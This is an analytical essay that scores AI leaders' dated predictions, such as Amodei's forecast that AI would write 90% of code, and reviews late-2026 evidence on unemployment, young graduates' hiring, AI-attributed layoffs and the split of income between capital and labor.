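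Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year under the name jessicata, marked the "90 percent of the code" prediction "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is a poor measure of how much work AI has done. A commenter replied that lines are still the natural meaning of the phrase. The commenter's reading is correct, but the share of lines matters little, as Taylor says.

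### How Amodei defended it

Amodei has not said the forecast was wrong. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range that reaches his predicted 90% only at the top. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research objected that he had taken the claim back without clearly correcting it, so journalists reasonably reported the "absolutely true" part.

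Amodei defended the prediction most fully in February 2026, in Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said, "That happened, at least at some places," and dated the prediction to "eight or nine months ago", when it was eleven months old. The error matters a little because it moves the end of the six-month period from September to November or December 2025.

This is a reinterpretation under the categories used for other forecasters, since "at least at some places" is much narrower than "the code". It resembles Hinton's later claim that he had meant only image analysis. But in the same answer, Amodei rightly called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He described stages in which AI first writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of an engineer's whole job (testing features, setting up machines, writing memos), then all of today's job, with a 90%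 fall in demand for engineers coming later still. In remarks quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, he said a company at the first stage usually needs "just as many software engineers", or more. That is consistent with what he had said in March 2025, so critics who called the forecast false because Anthropic hadn't fired its engineers misunderstood his prediction.

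### How late was it?

Anthropic's own code did reach the predicted share. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs its programming tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code by hand in over two months and had submitted 49 sets of changes in two days. Cherny put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson said 70% to 90%. The spokesperson was closer, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the share of merged code written by Claude as more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic put the share at over 90% for September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

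Other leading companies were a little behind. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at about 80% the same month, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, though that figure includes code that people and AI wrote together. Microsoft was at about 30% in January. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports an industry-wide share of 47%, based on a survey by the software company JetBrains.

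| Reading of "the code" | Share around September 2025 | When it reached 90% | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | By October 2025 | A month at most |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Between May and September 2026 | 8 to 12 months |
| New code at Google | About 50% | Later than April 2026 | At least 7 months |
| Code across the industry | Perhaps 20% to 40% | Not by October 2026 | More than a year so far |
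| Every line anyone generates | Unknown | Possibly by March 2026 | Perhaps 6 months |

The last row comes from Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post that checked the forecast a year later. The blogger expected to laugh at the forecast but concluded that AI might well have written 90% of all lines of code produced that day, because people were using it to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. The estimate may be right, but it can't be checked because nobody can count those programs.

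The AI-written share of merged code at Anthropic seems to be the best test that is still generous to Amodei. By that measure, his forecast was wrong at the deadline and came true about a year later. Redwood Research read "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months, which would give a Brier score of 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. The Redwood author expected the share to reach the 90% mark 9 to 15 months after the original forecast. It took 14 to 18 months, so that estimate was probably a bit too optimistic as well. A forecast in March 2025 that the share would stay in the low single digits would have missed the October figure by more than Amodei's did.

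AI's share of the code doesn't measure how much human work it replaced. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, The Decoder reports, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter, according to the company's filing. If an engineer still wrote as many lines by hand as in 2024, AI would write seven of every eight lines (88%) at eight times the output, and 98% at 45 times. AI's share can therefore pass 90% without AI replacing anything that people used to write. At Anthropic it clearly did replace some, as Cherny's case shows.

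Amodei has since made bigger claims about programming. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do, a period that ends in January 2027. In the February interview he gave "one or two years" for end-to-end coding. The second range starts where the first ends, so he had either become slightly less confident within a month or meant a more demanding test.

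### Agents, engineers and superintelligence

Other AI leaders made dated forecasts in the same period, and several of the deadlines fall within weeks of each other.

| Speaker | When | Claim | Final deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Altman | January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Met in software |
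| Zuckerberg | January 2025 | AI as "a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| Zuckerberg | April 2025 | AI writes most code for Meta's AI work | October 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Musk | June 2025 | Superintelligence "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open |
| Mostaque | 2025 | AI better and cheaper at any job done on a screen | End of 2026 | Open |
| Altman | July 2025 | "Entire classes of jobs will go away" | None | No test possible |
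| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI does most professional tasks | August 2027 | Open |
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft | By 2025 | AI generates 95% of all code | About 2030 | Open |

Altman wrote in a blog post that in 2025 the first AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps without someone directing each one) might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Because he wrote only that this "may" happen, the prediction could hardly fail. It came true at companies like Anthropic and Google, where AI was writing about half of the new code by the fall. Elsewhere the change was harder to find. Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that people said they were starting lots of projects with coding agents, but that he saw no "renaissance of software".

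His July remarks to the bankers about whole classes of jobs disappearing gave no timeframe, so they can't be scored, though customer support jobs, at least, had clearly not disappeared.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer and write code. He was right about the coding but early about the rest of the job. Anthropic describes a junior employee as someone who fixes the button they are told to fix, and a more experienced one as someone who gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down, and works out the approach. By December 2025 the best models could write the code for either job, but engineers still had to check the models' work and correct their direction. The leading coding models came from Meta's rivals.

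In his second forecast, he said that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI projects. Meta's target for 2026 was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they commit. This target doesn't show how much code AI actually wrote. If every engineer wrote the same amount, meeting it would guarantee an AI share of only about 49% across the company, just under half, though the true share could be much higher.

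Taylor graded Musk's forecast for 2025 "mostly false", adding that the models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. But the forecast failed, because at the end of that year the models still couldn't do some things an office temp could. Musk had meanwhile repeated the claim in stronger words, promising an AI "smarter than any human at anything" in 2025 or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure", this time with no hedge on the later date. The deadline moved 12 months in the 15 months between the two statements, or about ten months per year. His self-driving dates slipped at the same rate.

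Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that within 12 to 18 months AI would match people at most professional tasks and fully automate most of what lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers do at a computer. The first prediction is about capability, but the second sounds like a forecast of adoption. Licensing rules and malpractice insurers could delay adoption, as in radiology, especially for lawyers. Suleyman had also said in 2025 that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons", a claim that no finite test could confirm.

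The modest forecasts drew less attention. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models could work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. His prediction came true for software.

### What the dissenters predicted

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and LeCun took Huang's side. But Huang had himself forecast that spring that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI itself. He gave no date, and his forecast doesn't rule out large job losses. If a firm replaced ten clerks with one clerk and a chatbot, that would fit both his forecast and Amodei's.

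At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that within five years nobody in their right mind would still be using today's kind of language model as the main part of an AI system. That deadline is January 2030. So far the evidence is against him, since the models that took over the programming at Anthropic and Google are language models.

Economists and policy analysts mostly argued from history. Atkinson (2025), who heads a technology think tank, replied to Amodei in the *Wall Street Journal* that people had adapted to earlier disruptions. He cited Frey and Osborne's 47% as an earlier false alarm about how many jobs technology would eliminate, though they had rejected that reading of the figure in 2018. The past two centuries support his argument, but he gave no figure for the next five years that could be checked later.

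The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI could do or help with about 20% of the tasks in the US economy, and that companies would find it worth automating 23% of those within ten years. That is less than 5% of all tasks by 2034. If companies have automated most professional tasks by August 2027, as Suleyman predicted, Acemoglu's estimate will already have proved too low.

A few less famous forecasters were more precise than any of the executives. In Taylor's collection, Guive Assadi puts the chance that US unemployment stays above 10% for any six months in the following five years at under 30%. Assadi meant this as scepticism, but it is compatible with Amodei's claim that such a rate "could" happen. A 25% chance would fit Assadi's forecast and still be alarming. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks,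 such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and Taylor marked him correct. Another contributor, Taylor Lunt, predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. That forecast is still open, but there is some evidence against it, since Google says AI agents helped it finish one complex migration six times faster than a year earlier.

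A major forecast from Anthropic will soon come due. In 2025 the company said it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel prize winners in most fields and to work alone for weeks, in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei sounded less sure at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he gave a 70% or 80% chance of something similar in two to four years, which could mean as late as March 2029. Redwood Research has predicted that Anthropic's forecast will be proved clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It expects that by early 2027 AI will make research engineering at the leading labs about twice as fast, and will succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

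## What happened to employment by late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than the 4.2% in May 2025, when Amodei gave his warning to Axios. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because the labor force shrank, by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Official unemployment includes only people who are looking for work, so people who stop looking are no longer counted.

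The shrinking labor force could hide some damage, but not much. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed at 6.9 million. If the labor force had not shrunk by a million, and those extra people were all unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labor force, for reasons unrelated to AI. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months. With net immigration near zero, he said, most estimates suggest that this is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

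### What it would take to reach 10%

Unemployment would have to rise 6 points in 42 months, or about 0.14 points a month, to reach the low end of Amodei's range by May 2030. In a labor force of about 172 million, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by roughly 250,000 a month.

Unemployment has risen faster than that in the past. Between December 2007 and October 2009 it went from 5% to 10%, or 0.23 points a month. At that speed, a rise from 4% to 10% would take about 26 months, so it could start as late as March 2028 and still meet the deadline. Low unemployment through 2027 would therefore make the forecast less likely to come true but wouldn't refute it. Reaching 20% would require a rise of 0.38 points a month, which is faster than in that recession, and it would have to last nearly twice as long.

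Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has made a forecast that can be checked much sooner. In July 2026 he wrote that he expected no noticeable rise in unemployment over the following year, or at least none "because of AI", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. He and Amodei could both be right if the rise starts after July 2027. If unemployment rises before then, McCrory's forecast will be harder to score because people will argue about whether AI was the cause.

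### New graduates

Amodei's warning was mainly about entry-level jobs, and the overall unemployment rate is a poor measure of those. The New York Fed publishes separate figures for recent college graduates. The latest, in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), show 5.2% unemployed, down from 5.8% in the bank's initial figures for early 2025. The share who are underemployed, meaning that they work in jobs that don't usually require a degree, rose from about 41% to 42.5%.

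Recent U.S. college graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the end of that advantage to early 2019, before both the pandemic and ChatGPT. By June 2026, recent graduates' unemployment rate exceeded the average worker's by the widest margin on record. AI can't have started this trend, though it may have made it worse.

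Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, worried that for the class of 2026 "we could see the highest unemployment rate among them in years". In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this against government survey data for June, July and August. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

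An average across all graduates can hide losses in particular majors. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that graduates in the majors most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and their earnings were 13% lower. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate doesn't capture that loss, because a programmer who ends up working in a shop still counts as employed.

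### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first published in August 2025 and since updated. The study uses records from ADP, a payroll company, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, divides them into five groups, and tracks employment in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

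Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. That left 19% fewer young workers in exposed jobs than if those jobs had grown as fast as the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The same calculation for young workers gave 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but used a different method, so 13, 16 and 19 aren't a trend.

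A gap this large barely affects national unemployment because it involves so few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs at the start. The gap is at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. It also arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

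These jobs are a rough stand-in for the entry-level office work Amodei had in mind. They have fallen 11% in three and a half years, whereas he warned of losing half. The gap between them and less exposed jobs widened by 4 points in 11 months. At that rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which would be terrible for people leaving college but still short of his figure. This projection isn't very reliable, because AI is improving too quickly to assume a constant rate.

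### Is AI the cause?

Other changes also affected young office workers after 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, which hurt software companies that depended on cheap borrowing. Technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Remote work may also have made junior staff harder to train, or easier to replace with workers abroad.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the factor being tested. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. The ranges are based on the paper's reported standard errors.

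| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which also kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring by technology firms doesn't explain it either, because the gap remains when those firms and computer occupations are excluded.

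The serious problem is that controlling for education halves the gap, and the range then includes zero. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI, as Olson's dates suggest. Or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. These results don't show which explanation is right, though a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree is some evidence for the second.

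Critics are also right that employment in exposed and unexposed jobs was already diverging before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, as other researchers have found. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that exposed jobs were back at about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall wasn't a return to normal. Critics are right, too, that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

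The best evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users have Claude do a task for them or help them do it. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where people mostly ask for help. Interest rates and remote work give no reason to expect this difference. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports similar behavior by employers in France, where since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, while fewer contracts have ended. AI has probably caused some of the American gap, but 19% is a poor estimate of how much, and the researchers call their findings descriptive.

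### Why other studies found nothing

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found little change in the mix of occupations after ChatGPT's release. They used a dissimilarity index, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupations to restore an earlier mix. If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rise from 5% to 7%, the index is 2%. Brookings describes the result for the first 33 months after ChatGPT as broad stability. The mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* quotes the researchers as saying that this was "not a large difference" and began before AI was widespread.

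That result dates from October 2025, so it doesn't cover the past year. The index would also miss some changes in young people's employment. If every occupation hired 10% fewer beginners and kept its older staff, the mix of occupations could stay nearly the same.

McCrory's July 2026 finding that unemployment hadn't risen among exposed workers relative to others has a similar limitation. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had one. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened, and an earlier paper he wrote with his colleague Maxim Massenkoff is one of two that Anthropic (2026) cites for weaker growth in exposed entry-level jobs. His work is therefore consistent with the Stanford study. An AI company has an obvious interest in reassuring research, but this research also contradicts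 its chief executive's warnings, which makes it easier to believe.

Studies that pool all ages tend to find no effect for the same reason that the national rate has barely moved. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and detected no effect on employment, though real pay grew more slowly where people used Claude most.

### Companies that buy AI

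The companies that spend most on AI are growing, when they should be shrinking if AI replaces workers. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched AI spending at 21,559 US firms, recorded by the payments company Ramp, with staff records from the data company Revelio Labs. The heaviest spenders increased their headcount by about 10% over the two years after adoption, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Headcount at light spenders did not change significantly.

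Ramp sells services to growing companies, so its customers aren't typical. Another problem is that successful companies have money for both software and staff. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), which identifies adopters from job advertisements instead of spending, found that adopters had been growing faster even before they adopted AI. In that data, senior headcount rose by 31% and junior headcount by only 6%, a much worse result for junior staff than Ramp's.

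Even if AI did make these companies grow, total employment could still fall. In a reply quoted by Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson argued this could happen because adopters may grow by taking customers from other firms. Suppose two rivals have 100 employees each, and one adopts AI and grows to 110 while the other shrinks to 80. A study of adopters would show a 10% gain, although the two firms together lost 10 jobs.

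Revelio Labs also found that employers had advertised fewer jobs exposed to AI, especially junior ones, whether or not they had deployed any AI themselves. If employers are cutting back because of what they expect AI to do, forecasts like Amodei's may be partly self-fulfilling.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Employers attributed 87,714 of the job cuts they announced in the first five months of 2026 to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That was 22% of announced cuts but about 1% of all layoffs and dismissals, since American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Ellison, writing in Forkast, mistakenly calls the 22% a share of all layoffs.

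Even that 1% depends on companies' own explanations, so it could be too high or too low. A chief executive who overhired in 2021 would rather tell investors that AI has made the firm efficient than admit the mistake. But a company can leave junior posts empty because of AI without announcing it.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, carried out that summer for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. If the 3% holds for the whole workforce, that is about 5 million people, far more than employers have announced. But people who lose a job often don't know the real reason, and the survey doesn't count jobs that employers never advertised.

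### Why capable models haven't emptied offices

By September 2026 AI was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code, yet employment in most office jobs had hardly changed, partly because most companies use AI lightly. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that 78% of US firms use it, but executives had seen little effect on productivity or employment. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow", mostly subscriptions to existing products. Ramp classed firms as "high-intensity" if they spent about $30 per employee a month, which is less than the average American worker earns in an hour.

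AI may be starting to affect employment. In a worldwide business survey by S&P Global, the share of companies reporting that AI had reduced their staff over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting an increase. The previous survey had found a neutral or slightly positive effect. The 5-point figure is a difference between shares of companies, so it doesn't mean that 5% of jobs were lost.

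AI also still fails at parts of most jobs. McCrory found no occupation in the government's database in which Claude handles every task, and people with more expertise got better results from it and recovered better from its errors. People still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits how much AI can increase their output. A worker can get at most twice as much done if AI instantly does half of the job, and at most ten times as much if it does 90%.

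Whether employers then need fewer people depends on how much more their customers want to buy. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and it can also apply to labor.

Suppose 100 programmers make 100 apps a year, and AI lets each of them make two. If wages are the only cost and competition passes on the whole saving, the price halves. If customers then order 250 apps a year, the work takes 125 programmers, but if they order only 150, it takes 75. In general, if productivity rises by a factor of *a* and the price elasticity of demand is *e* (roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%), employment is multiplied by *a* to the power (*e* − 1), so it grows only if *e* is greater than 1.

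The condition is stricter when wages are only part of the cost. If half of the original price covers costs other than wages, doubling productivity lowers the price by only a quarter, but customers still have to double their orders to keep everyone employed. That requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.4, which is high for most products.

In May 2026, Amodei said that people would do the remaining 10% of a job and become ten times as productive. This assumes that customers want ten times as much. They might want that much more software, but probably not ten times as many tax returns. Lichtenberg points out that the paradox also takes time to work, because new uses have to appear and workers have to move to them. But Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology. Once AI can also do the last 10%, extra orders will create no work for people.

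### Anthropic's three scenarios

In June 2026 Anthropic published a plan for how the US government should respond to job losses from AI, based on three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | How Anthropic describes it | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Normal headline figures, but skills lose value faster than workers can adapt | Investment accounts for all citizens, wage insurance, training grants |
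| About 10% | As bad as a recession, with some job searches lasting years | Longer unemployment benefits, rules to slow the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting mass unemployment while output breaks records | Possibly a basic income, new taxes and public funds that own stakes in AI |

Anthropic gives no probabilities or dates for these scenarios, so they can't be scored as forecasts. The third also doesn't specify which peak in unemployment it refers to. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933, so Amodei's 20% would exceed the 2020 peak but not the 1933 one. In November 2026 the rate was one percentage point below the mildest scenario.

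Executives' plans fit the mildest prediction. Those in the Atlanta Fed's study expected AI to reduce their companies' headcount by an average of 1.2% over three years. The same reduction across the whole economy would be about 2 million jobs, and unemployment would be about 5% if nobody who lost a job found another.

For unemployment to reach 10%, experienced workers would have to lose jobs as well as young ones, and the Stanford researchers find no clear sign of that so far. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations held less than 6% of all jobs in 2022. If the share were the same nationally and all those jobs disappeared, unemployment would still be a little under 10%. The first group to watch is people aged 26 to 30. Their employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen about 5 points behind, a difference small enough to be chance.

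An ordinary recession could also push unemployment to 10%, so that rate alone wouldn't show that AI was the cause. In a recession, output falls, and builders and factory workers are usually among the first to lose their jobs. If AI were the cause, output should keep growing and job losses should be mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI.

To tell a temporary shock from a permanent one, economists would need to follow the people who lost jobs. If most of them found similar work within a year or two, the shock would be temporary, as in the second scenario and earlier recessions. If they stayed out of work while companies grew, the permanent shock of the third scenario would be more likely. Anthropic warns that some of its proposals for a temporary shock, such as those that tie income more closely to having a job, could make a permanent one worse.

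Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action, while also watching wages, underemployment and the size of the labor force. The other measures matter because the unemployment rate can fall even when employers cut jobs, as it did in November. If displaced workers stopped looking for work, the rate could stay near 4% while millions of them were without jobs.

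## Predictions about capital and wages, and the division of income by late 2026

Workers can keep their jobs and still receive a smaller part of what the economy produces. In March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman predicted in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that "even more power will shift from labor to capital" as software did more of people's work, and that most people would end up worse off if public policy didn't adapt (Altman, 2021). He expected the price of many kinds of labor to "fall toward zero" once powerful enough AI joined the workforce. Economists track the division of income with the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share, the part that goes to owners of assets such as companies, machines and land.

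Altman wanted the government to tax capital and hand out the proceeds, but Congress has passed nothing like it. Each year, large companies would give 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to an "American Equity Fund", and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. He valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in ten years, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax. The tax would then raise 2.5% of $136 trillion, or $3.4 trillion a year, which is roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

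### What came due in March 2026

Altman gave a five-year deadline in only one sentence, which said that "computer programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice".

Altman's claim about legal documents came true early. By 2024 ChatGPT could read a contract and write a merger agreement comparable to a junior lawyer's rough first draft. His claim about medical advice came true too, since chatbots now routinely answer questions about symptoms and test results, though he didn't say the advice would be good. Whether the programs "can think" depends on what "think" means, and he offered no test.

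Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, marks the sentence wrong because no system does these things reliably "at professional standard without human oversight". Altman set neither condition. The site also gives his deadline as 2025 instead of March 2026, and faults him because AI doesn't do assembly-line work or serve as a general companion. He gave those predictions a decade, so they remain open until March 2031. He only said "maybe" about companions, and plenty of people already talk to chatbots for company. He was too cautious about science, because he expected new discoveries in the decades after 2031 and AI systems had found new results in mathematics by 2025.

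His economic claims have done worse. Wages have not fallen toward zero, but that prediction can't be proved wrong as he worded it, because whenever wages hold up he can say that AI isn't yet "sufficiently powerful". The essay's title refers to a world he asked readers to imagine, in which the price of everything, including housing and food, halves every two years. He didn't give a date. At that rate prices would have fallen 82% by March 2026, but American consumer prices rose by about a quarter.

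The price of AI itself has fallen even faster than that. In a 2025 essay quoted by PC Gamer, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold a year. By then he had also slightly walked back his prediction about capital and labor, from saying what "will" happen to warning only that the balance of power between them "could" easily go wrong.

### Who gets the money

In September 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told the *Financial Times* that AI would create "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits" and "make a few people much richer and most people poorer", according to Fortune. He blamed capitalism, not AI. He gave no date, so nobody can score the prediction. Two months later he repeated the point and added that the big technology companies' investments couldn't pay off without replacing human labor, as Fortune (2025) reported.

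Investment in AI could pay off without replacing workers. The Harvard economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that American spending on data centers and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year. This is about 5% of what employers pay all American workers. Investors will also want a profit, but if AI made those workers 10% more productive, it would create enough value to pay for the investment, though employers might still prefer to cut staff.

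Dario Amodei also expects extreme inequality, combined with very fast growth. Fortune (2026) reports that his January 2026 essay warned of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and the political influence they would buy, and that he and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, reports that Amodei thought sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year was plausible. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% growth and in under four at 20%.

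In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warned of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He hedged, writing that "we risk" this outcome and that he saw a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss, but he hadn't backed away from the January essay. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he would consider a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Altman had proposed something similar five years earlier.

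Elon Musk expects the opposite for ordinary people. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would bring a "universal high income", and two years later he said work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. That forecast can't be proved wrong until 2045. In January 2026 he added that people needn't worry about saving for retirement. Like Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, this advice would do real damage if people followed it and the forecast came true late, as Musk's forecasts usually do.

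Musk and Hinton both expect machines to do most of the work, but they disagree about whether people who own no machines will get any of the output. That depends on politics at least as much as on technology.

### Hammers and hands

In December 2025, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more careful argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that AI will make his argument correct in the future.

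The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms switch between workers and machines. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2.

Suppose the amount of capital per worker doubles. Each machine then earns less, because extra machines add less to what a worker can produce. Relative to wages, the return on a unit of capital is multiplied by 2^(−1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. There are twice as many units, so the ratio of total capital income to total labor income is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/σ). The ratio rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

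In the table, capital starts with 40% of income and labor with 60%. The wage figures assume that σ stays the same as capital grows and that nothing else changes.

| σ | Return on capital relative to wages | Capital income relative to labor income | New capital share | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −63% | −26% | 33% | +44% |
| 1 | −50% | No change | 40% | +32% |
| 1.5 | −37% | +26% | 46% | +22% |

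In the last row, capital income starts at two-thirds of labor income (40/60 = 0.67). That ratio rises 26% to 0.84, which gives a capital share of 0.84/1.84, or 46%.

Wages rise in every row. They rise even where labor's share falls from 60% to 54%, because total output there grows by about 35%, so pay can rise while labor's share falls. For most people to get poorer, as Hinton predicts, machines would have to take over workers' tasks fast enough to reduce the demand for workers, instead of just giving each worker more equipment. If a machine could do everything a person does, employers wouldn't pay the person more than the machine costs to run, which is what happened to Leontief's horses.

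Most economists think σ has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that σ in the US economy is roughly 0.45 to 0.87, meaning that capital doesn't easily replace labor. With σ in that range, accumulating capital has tended to raise labor's share of income, so inequality from this source has corrected itself. Trammell and Patel also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which makes sense only if labor is the bottleneck.

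AI could change σ because robots could do the work of both the tools and the people who use them. The old estimates are of little help in predicting whether it will, since the studies end in 2017 and cover machines that needed people to run them.

### Would capital take everything?

Trammell and Patel expect the capital share to approach 100% once labor stops limiting production. They measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and every asset gained equally, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. They think it would go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because companies would gain far more than houses, and 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. The highest national income Gini on record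 is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

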